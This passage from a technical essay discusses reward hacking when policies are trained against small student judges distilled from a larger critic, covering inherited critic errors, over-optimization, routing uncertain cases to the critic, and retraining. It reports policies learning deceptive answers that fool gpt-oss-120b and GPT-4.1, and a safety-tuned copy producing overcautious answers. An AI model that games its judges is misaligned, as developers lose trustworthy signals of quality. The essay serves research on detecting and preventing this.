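GPT-4.1 shared gpt-oss-120b's weakness. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a fixed rival model, the same Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%. GPT-4.1 had played no part in the training, received a different kind of instruction and compared answers instead of scoring them one at a time. The policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical questions, but another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning student that compared pairs of answers, scored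 86.2% on them. Policies that started from the two Qwen models did not do as well on this benchmark, so the strategy does not work equally well from every starting model.

A result from Kenton and colleagues may help explain why one strategy works so widely. They trained on only a fifth of their mathematics problems and concluded that learning to convince a judge generalizes more easily than learning to solve the problems. They suggest this is because a judge makes the same mistakes on many questions, while the mathematics needed varies between questions. A policy that finds such a mistake can use it on requests it has never seen.

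### Student errors and inherited errors

With a score-only student, the policy ends up producing answers that the student rates near 9 but the critic rates low. If the critic is right, these ratings are the student's errors. Training the student on the critic's labels for such answers could in principle correct them.

When the student has copied the critic's reasoning, the policy arrives at answers that both models rate too highly. The student inherited these errors from the critic, so more labels from the same critic would only confirm them.

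A student's training examples came from ordinary language models and probably contained few answers like these, if any, so it is a little odd that the student can inherit a mistake about them. It is very unlikely to have memorized the critic's wrong verdicts. More likely, it learned how the critic reaches a verdict, including where that process goes wrong. The answers that exploited students that had learned to reason without the critic's example did not fool the critic, which supports this reading.

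Another possibility is that the students already had this weakness. GPT-4.1 was fooled by the same answers even though it taught none of the students, so the weakness may be common among capable language models. Copying the reasoning would then have removed enough of a student's own errors that the policy had to exploit one that most judges share. The results for the smallest reasoning student fit this explanation quite well. It has 1.7 billion parameters and presumably kept many errors of its own. The critic's scores for its policies rose higher than those for policies trained with the score-only student of that size, but then fell.

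A small experiment on transfer is consistent with either reading. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained policies on school mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5 models directly as judges. He then gave the wrong answers those judges had accepted to a Llama model that was not used in training. On a scale where 0 means that Llama accepted these answers no more often than ordinary wrong ones and 1 means that it accepted all of them, answers accepted by the smallest Qwen judge scored 0.05 and −0.18. Answers accepted by the two larger judges scored between 0.07 and 0.36, although some of the answers behind the higher scores were correct and had been misread as wrong. An answer that gets past a better judge seems somewhat more likely to get past others.

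The inherited errors are more troublesome for a developer. If a policy has exploited a score-only student, having the critic rescore the finished policy's answers exposes the exploitation. With a reasoning student, the critic gives the policy's answers excellent scores, and they would also pass if the developer had GPT-4.1 check them. People found the problem by reading the answers.

### What a reasoning student costs

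The benefit of copied reasoning depended on its length. Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b label the data again at lower reasoning settings and trained 8-billion-parameter students on the shorter reasoning.

| Reasoning setting | Tokens per verdict | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Policies exploited the low-setting student badly. Critic scores were higher at the medium setting, especially for the Qwen2.5 policy, but on average they were still lower than at the high setting. A higher score can also mean that a policy is better at deceiving the critic, so the comparison doesn't establish that longer reasoning produces better answers.

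At 982 tokens per verdict, much of the saving from distillation is gone. The policy training ran on four machines with eight A100 processors each, and the reasoning student needed four more machines of the same kind. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, so scoring alone used

$$32 \times 120 = 3{,}840$$

processor-hours. From the published settings, training such a student took roughly 800 to 1,500 processor-hours, which means that a single policy run spent between two and five times as much on using the student as on making it. A student that compared answers in pairs was dearer still. Eight answers to one instruction need eight scores, but at least 28 comparisons, and training took about six times as long.

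Judging every step with 982 tokens of reasoning would be impractical in a game like NetHack, where ONI's 2 billion steps would require about 2 trillion tokens. A score-only student writes a single digit, so it uses little enough compute to judge every step, but every policy in this experiment exploited that kind of student.

### The missing comparison

The experiment doesn't show how much of the exploitation is due to distillation, because neither the main results nor the appendices include a policy trained directly on gpt-oss-120b's judgments. The only judge that Liu and colleagues used without first training it on the critic's labels was the small Qwen3 4B.

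The results already answer part of this question. The answers that exploited the score-only students got low scores from gpt-oss-120b, so training a policy directly on gpt-oss-120b would not have encouraged them. The students introduced those weaknesses. But gpt-oss-120b has at least one serious weakness of its own, and a policy trained directly on it would earn high rewards if it found the same deceptive strategy. The results don't show whether it would find that strategy sooner or later than the policies trained on students, or not at all within 1,200 steps.

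Indirect evidence weakly suggests that a policy would take longer to fool gpt-oss-120b than its students, because it is far larger. Within each family of models that Wang used as direct judges, policies fooled the larger judge less thoroughly. With the smaller of his two policies, the Qwen2.5 judge with 1.5 billion parameters ended up accepting nearly all wrong answers, while the one with 7 billion came to accept about 37% of the wrong answers it would have rejected at the start. However, size isn't a reliable guide across families. For three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from different developers, that share ranged from 37% to 85%.

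A direct run might have been feasible. gpt-oss-120b is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token and so takes less compute to run than its size suggests. If people had read some of the answers, even a few hundred steps would have shown whether the critic's own score was starting to diverge from the quality of the answers.

### Cheap scoring and over-optimization

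A student's errors matter more the longer a policy trains on it, and a cheap student makes long training affordable. The arithmetic is simplest when the developer doesn't train the policy at all but samples $n$ answers and keeps the one the student scores highest. The KL divergence is then

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which comes to 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000, the largest number that Gao and colleagues tried. Moving from the first figure to the second takes sixty times as many verdicts. At the 0.8 cents per verdict worked out earlier for GPT-6.2 Astra, it would raise the price of one question from $8 to $480, and most developers would stop well before that. With a small student the extra verdicts cost next to nothing, so there is no bill to stop anyone from going past the peak. The student's own score gives no warning either, since it goes on rising.

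In the 2026 experiment, each step of reinforcement learning scored at least 1,024 answers, so 1,200 steps used at least 1.2 million verdicts from the student, more than seven for each of the roughly 164,000 the critic had supplied. If Liu and colleagues had trained a policy directly on the same number of critic verdicts, the run would have ended after 160 steps at most. The policies trained on reasoning students made their sudden jump, which probably marks the discovery of the deceptive strategy, no earlier than about step 700. A direct run might never have got that far, whereas the student's extra verdicts allowed enough training for the policy to find the critic's weak spot. A direct run would also have had much less time to learn anything useful, so this is not an argument that direct training makes better use of the critic's verdicts.

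How much training can a given number of labels support? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit. They assume that the true quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the student learned from $M$ comparisons and the policy may move by a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average improvement cannot exceed

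$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a particular request, so it reflects how much a comparison made for one request helps with another. The limit has two parts because either the policy's movement or the information in the labels can be the constraint. When $K$ is small, the policy hasn't moved far enough to use the information in the labels. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, the policy has used all of that information, and further movement can only follow the student's errors.

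The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in measured gains in tests where a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels and the students had 0.6 to 4 billion. Those tests selected or reweighted the original policy's answers instead of training a new policy by reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence for the same improvement, so a developer can't rely on setting $K$ to the logarithm to find the right stopping point.

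Because the limit on improvement depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons, it grows much more slowly than the cost of the critic. If every comparison is relevant to every request ($p = 1$), going from 10,000 comparisons to a million multiplies the critic's cost by a hundred and raises the limit by about 21%. With a score-only student, a hundred times as many verdicts may cost less than the electricity for the policy, but all of the extra optimization is against the same labels.

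## Calling the language model back: routing and retraining

A fixed set of labels can improve a policy only up to a point, after which further training helps only if new judgments are added. A developer can use the small student for most judgments and the critic for some. The developer can query the critic during scoring whenever the student's confidence is low, or pause between rounds of training and have the critic label the policy's current behavior.

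### What a partial return costs

If the student scores everything and a share $q$ of cases also goes to the critic, the average cost per judgment is

$$c = c_{student} + q \cdot c_{critic}$$

Suppose a student verdict costs 0.01 and a critic verdict costs 1. At $q$ = 10%, the average cost per case is 0.11, about a ninth of the cost of always using the critic. The critic accounts for 0.10 of that average, so making the student free would lower it only to 0.10, while halving $q$ would lower it to 0.06. The saving therefore depends mostly on how few cases the developer can send to the critic without missing the ones that matter.

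### Finding the comparisons the student should not decide

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, paired an 8-billion-parameter reward model with a judge, DeepSeek-R1, which is a far larger reasoning model. The reward model learned from about 6,800 human comparisons of chatbot answers, not from DeepSeek-R1's verdicts. The judge's instructions list six criteria for a good answer, including safety.

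The reward model reads a request with two answers and outputs a number $g$, which is positive if it judges the first answer better. Xu and colleagues chose to compare pairs because a model that rates answers one at a time can give scores with an arbitrary offset. Two such models might give very different scores but agree on every comparison, so a developer would be wrong to treat the difference between their scores as a sign of uncertainty.

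To measure uncertainty, they used a method that estimates how far a new input lies from the training data. The network turns each pair into a list of features, $\phi$. After training, one more pass over the training data records which combinations of features it covered, in a matrix $\Sigma$ whose entries shrink where coverage is good. The uncertainty is

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\, \phi^{\top} \Sigma\, \phi}$$

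with λ set to 10 (this λ has nothing to do with the penalty weight). For a familiar pair $u$ is close to 1, and it grows as the features move away from anything in the training data. The model's final answer is $g/u$, so unfamiliarity pulls it towards a tie.

Routing by $u$ treats close calls differently from unfamiliar cases. If a pair resembles many in the training data on which people disagreed, $g$ is near zero but $u$ stays low, so the pair does not go to the judge. Xu and colleagues intended this, since a stronger judge can do little to resolve a real difference of opinion. For norms, a well-represented borderline case, such as glancing at an unfolded letter, would stay with the student. An unfamiliar one, such as holding an envelope up to a lamp, would go to the critic, provided that the student's features mark it as unusual.

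### How both verdicts enter the update

The policy writes four answers to each request, which makes six pairs. The reward model judges all six. If $u$ is above a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 judges the pair instead, and its verdict becomes a difference of 2, 0 or −2. Each answer then gets an advantage, the average of its differences from the other three:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq i} d(i,j)$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

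In an example with invented numbers, the tidying agent compares four actions, and the student wrongly prefers the lamp to the tray by 0.4, to leaving the letter on the desk by 0.7 and to opening it by 1.0. The lamp's advantage is the average of these, 0.7, so training encourages it. If the comparison with the tray goes to the critic, which prefers the tray, the 0.4 becomes −2 and the advantage falls to −0.1, so training now discourages the lamp. However, the critic's verdict has a fixed size, so like a yes/no label it doesn't record how serious a violation is.

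### Results against random routing

A fair test of routing has to hold the number of judge calls fixed, since calling a better judge more often would help however the developer picked the cases. Xu and colleagues therefore compared their router with one that sent the judge the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

| Share sent to DeepSeek-R1 | RewardBench, by uncertainty | RewardBench, at random | RM-Bench, by uncertainty | RM-Bench, at random |
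|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 9–11% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 24–27% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 42–44% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, routing 9% of the pairs by uncertainty was as accurate as routing 42% of them at random.

The formula based on $c_{critic}$ underestimates how long uncertainty routing takes. Judging RewardBench took 107 seconds with the reward model alone and 1,113 seconds when every pair was sent on to the language model. With 24.1% of pairs sent on, the formula predicts about 350 seconds. Random routing took 361 seconds, but uncertainty routing took 540, probably because the language model reasons for longer about harder pairs. A developer who estimates $c_{critic}$ from average pairs will therefore underestimate the time needed. Even so, uncertainty routing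 reached 89.2% accuracy in 245 seconds, while random routing took 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

The gains for trained policies were smaller. On Arena-Hard, a policy trained without the judge won 28.1% of its comparisons with GPT-4. The win rate was 29.8% when 18% of pairs were routed to the judge by uncertainty, and 28.5% when a similar number were routed at random. The margin of error is about two points either way. Uncertainty routing was ahead at all three thresholds tried on this benchmark, which is mildly encouraging, but on MT-Bench, another benchmark, random routing did slightly better at the lowest number of calls. No policy was trained on DeepSeek-R1's verdicts alone, so the share of the possible gain that routing captured is unknown.

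The run was also too short to test resistance to exploitation. It covered about 19,500 requests in 76 batches of 256, whereas the policies that fooled gpt-oss-120b trained for many hundreds of steps. The threshold that sent 24% of RewardBench pairs to the judge sent only 6.6% of the policy's own pairs, which suggests that the policy had not moved far from the reward model's training data.

The safety questions are the part of RewardBench closest to norms, and routing hardly helped there. Accuracy on them rose from 89.4% to 90.0% when 42% of all pairs were routed to DeepSeek-R1 by uncertainty, and to 91.6% when the same number were routed at random. DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 91.1%, so there was little to gain from using it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Reasoning Is Not Free* when they switched reasoning on and off in the same judge models. Reasoning helped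 most in mathematics and coding, but on safety it helped little and sometimes hurt.

They also trained a router to decide when a judge should reason, and it matched the accuracy of constant reasoning at about half the cost. But a router tuned on cases that are inexpensive to judge could exceed its budget when the cases changed, so they trained it to stay within budget even on a worst-case mix of its training examples. This reduced its accuracy somewhat. Reinforcement learning has the same problem because the cases change as the policy does. If the developer limits costs by raising the threshold for calling the critic as the agent takes more unfamiliar actions, the critic will review fewer of them.

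### Mistakes the student makes with confidence

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that a judge that uses little compute and can refer cases elsewhere must be able to detect when its own judgments are unreliable. Even if a student's probabilities are well calibrated on cases like its training data, they may not be on the new cases that a policy produces.

*SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured the problem on two versions of Llama Guard 3, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. For example, the small guard wrongly flagged a question about how to dispose of a body in the video game *Hitman*, while the large one classified it as harmless. On one test set, the large guard was right and the small one wrong in just 5% of cases. A perfect router would have sent only those cases to the large guard, for a combined F1 of 81, compared with 67 for the small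 guard alone and 71 for the large one alone.

Sending a case to the large guard whenever the small guard estimated the probability of harm at between about 11% and 89% worked far less well. This rule had an average F1 of 35 across six test sets at identifying the cases where the large guard would correct the small one. Recalibrating the small guard's probabilities made the rule worse. Even perfectly calibrated probabilities would not indicate which uncertain cases the large guard could settle.

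Lee and colleagues got a better result, an average of 50, by training a separate small network to predict the correctable mistakes from the small guard's internal features. The network did worse than the simple rule on one of the six sets, and training it required examples with true labels. A developer without true labels could train the router on disagreements between the student and the critic, but it would then be another small model that learned from the old policy's actions.

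Routing removes only the loopholes that the student allows with low confidence. If the student wrongly allows two tricks, one with low confidence and one with high confidence, the first goes to the critic and is penalized. The second earns a full reward every time, so the policy drifts towards it.

One remedy is to send the critic a small random sample of the cases that the student is sure about. In the example above, a 1% sample raises the average cost only from 0.11 to about 0.12. Suppose the lamp trick has grown to a fifth of the agent's actions. It then occurs 2,000 times in 10,000 steps, and the sample sends about 20 of those instances to the critic. The sample is unlikely to miss a trick that the agent uses this often, though it would probably miss one that the agent has used only twice.

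None of this helps when the critic is wrong. With a distilled student, routing can even do harm, by restoring a critic's mistake that the student had failed to copy. A developer can also send cases to people when the critic itself is unsure, as Xu and colleagues suggest for the most uncertain pairs. How the developer measures that uncertainty matters. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked a GPT-5 judge to state the probability that one answer was better. The stated probabilities differed from the observed rates by 0.12 on average, compared with 0.27 for probabilities read off the model's output tokens. But cases where the critic is confidently wrong, as gpt-oss-120b was about the deceptive answers, still won't reach a person.

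### Renewing the student on the policy's own outputs

In Xu and colleagues' system, each verdict from the judge affects only one policy update, and the reward model never learns from it. Retraining the reward model on the verdicts, much as ONI does continuously, lets them influence later judgments too.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this in two settings. In one, the open model Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned AI alignment experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The experts stand in for people whose time is scarce. The student, which they call a proxy, started from the same model as the policy, so it was cheaper than the expert but no smaller than the policy.

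In the most successful version, the expert first writes a critique and a score from 0 to 100 for each of several thousand outputs of the untrained policy, and the student learns to reproduce both. The policy then trains on the student's scores for a few hundred steps. Next, the expert grades a fresh batch of the policy's current outputs, the student trains on those, and the policy resumes training from where it stopped.

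Ye and Benton also trained policies directly on the expert's scores, the comparison missing from the experiment with gpt-oss-120b. This took on the order of 100,000 graded outputs and raised the expert's score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They counted those gains as 100% and measured everything else against them:

| What supplied the reward | Stories: gain recovered | Research plans: gain recovered |
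|---|---|---|
| Untrained student with the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Student with a written grading guide, revised between rounds | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Student retrained on small batches | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Student retrained on large batches | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

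For the stories, the smallest batches that recovered 80% were 3,000 outputs at the start and 1,500 at each renewal, and the largest were 20,000 and 10,000. Very small batches would not have worked, because the first few examples made the student agree less with the expert, and only larger amounts made it agree more. (Each method ran only once or twice, and runs with the same data but different random seeds varied considerably.)

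The clearest evidence that fresh outputs matter comes from a side experiment on the stories. Ye and Benton took the student from each round and, without updating it further, used it to train a new policy from the beginning. The students from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gain, but the first, which had seen only the untrained policy's stories, did not. All of them agreed with the expert about equally well near the starting policy, so a test on early outputs would not have distinguished them. They differed on outputs from several hundred steps later, which is where a student should fail if the staleness argument is right.

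Retraining on fresh labels did not fix a student that learned only the expert's scores. Given as much data as the largest batches, the student agreed closely with the expert after each update, but each time the policy was over-optimizing against it within 200 steps. Score-only students also failed against policies in the gpt-oss-120b experiment. In small batches, training on the expert's critiques alone worked about as well as training on critiques and scores together. This would suit human experts, who may find it easier to say what is wrong with an action than to rate it consistently.

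The timing of a renewal also matters, because Ye and Benton found over-optimization hard to undo. In the version with written guides, they checked for it every 50 steps with about 100 expert grades. These checks and the choice between guides used most of the expert's samples.

Trying to use the expert more efficiently by picking the most informative outputs for it did not help with the written guides. One method picked the outputs on which the student's repeated grades varied most, and another picked those on which the student and expert disagreed most. Neither did better than random choice. A guide can use only five to ten examples, so selection might still help when a student trains on thousands.

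In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a language model instead examines the outputs that training is currently reinforcing. It describes any reward hacking it finds and turns the description into a new penalty. The method drops penalties that the policy no longer triggers. Examining reinforced outputs seems sensible for the tidying agent, because the lamp trick would be among them however sure the student was about it.

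Retraining can also cause instability. According to *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), earlier methods that alternated between updating the reward model and updating the policy collapsed after a certain number of batches, but a small change to the policy's update rule prevented this collapse.

### Why more of the critic's labels can't fix the critic

Ye and Benton measured success by the expert's own score, so a policy that had learned to fool the expert would have counted as a full recovery. Similarly, gpt-oss-120b judged the deceptive answers to be progress.

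Retraining can entrench an error the student inherited from the critic. Suppose the critic labels reading a letter acceptable whenever the envelope is already open. The student learns to do the same, and the agent starts to read every open letter. At the next retraining, those readings make up a large part of the new batch, and the critic labels them all acceptable. The student then trains on hundreds of new examples that reinforce its mistake, and its agreement with the critic rises.

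Correcting this requires labels from another source. People can supply them, and so can the environment if it records the relevant fact. For example, a sensor might record a broken seal, and NormGym's formulas record broken rules. A few human labels may be enough, because training has made the error common. If a fifth of the agent's actions involve reading open letters, a person who examines 20 random actions has a 99% chance of seeing at least one. But they may still miss the fault if the policy has learned to make its output look good.

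Researchers can also use human examples to retrain the reward model. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), a small reward model learns to distinguish the policy's answers from human-written ones. When the researchers froze this model, the policy could easily gain reward through answer length. Refitting the model to the policy's recent answers during training removed that shortcut. The method uses no critic and so inherits none of a critic's errors, although the policy can still pick up faults in the human examples.

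### Training the policy to act as if it had read the rule

A developer can also train a language model without a scoring model. A language model answers much better when the prompt includes the rubric, a weighted list of what a good answer should contain. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) train the model to give those better answers without seeing the rubric.

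The policy writes one answer from the request alone. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the request, the rubric and the policy's answer, and at each position gives its probabilities for the next token. Training moves the policy's probabilities towards the copy's by minimizing

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\ \pi_0(\cdot \mid x, R, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $R$ the rubric, $y_{<t}$ the answer so far, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_0$ the copy. $D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. Suppose an agent that plans in words has written "I pick up the envelope and". A copy given the rubric "do not read other people's letters" assigns a high probability to "place" and a low one to "open". The policy learns from that single word, whereas a judge would have given one score for the whole plan.

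Rezaei and colleagues compared this with ordinary training in which GPT-4o mini graded 16 answers to every request. They ran the comparison on four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and GPT-5.4 graded the results against the rubrics.

| | Self-distillation | Training with a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain, medical questions | 6.1 points | 5.9 points |
| Average gain, science questions | 4.9 points | 4.5 points |
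| Judge calls during training, medical | none | about 1.0 million |
| Judge calls during training, science | none | about 1.6 million |

The researchers treat ordinary training and self-distillation as equal in quality, since most results come from single runs. With a better judge, gpt-oss-120b, one of the models scored higher on science after ordinary training (39.2%) than after self-distillation (35.9%), but the two methods were level on medicine.

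The table compares each run at its best point, which favors judge-based training because some of those runs later got worse. In one medical run, the share of false claims in the judge-trained model's answers, as measured by GPT-5.4, rose from 30.5% to 45.1% as the answers grew longer. With self-distillation it rose to 35.1%. The frozen copy gives no score that the policy could raise by adding claims.

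This method uses no student reward model, so the policy has no student errors to exploit. But the policy learns the frozen copy's mistakes. If the copy applies the rule about letters only to sealed envelopes, the policy will too. The copy is the policy's starting model, and may misapply a norm that a large critic would apply correctly. The policy also learns any mistakes in the rubric.

Putting the rubric in the prompt raised medical scores by 43 to 46 points, and training through self-distillation kept roughly a fifth of that gain. The fraction is approximate because the two measurements used different graders and questions. Unlike a rubric written for a single medical question, a general norm is available whatever the user asks, so a developer whose agent can read text may get more compliance by leaving the norm in the prompt than by training on it.

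Two other papers apply self-distillation to written safety rules. *PolicyAlign* (2026) tries to keep the policy away from unsafe behaviour by using reverse KL divergence, a measure that heavily penalizes the policy for doing things the rule-reading copy would almost never do. *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* (2026) reports that a copy given safety principles tends towards short, overcautious answers, and that reverse KL makes this tendency stronger in the policy. It therefore adjusts the copy with ordinary supervised training before distillation, which improved both safety and helpfulness on three models.
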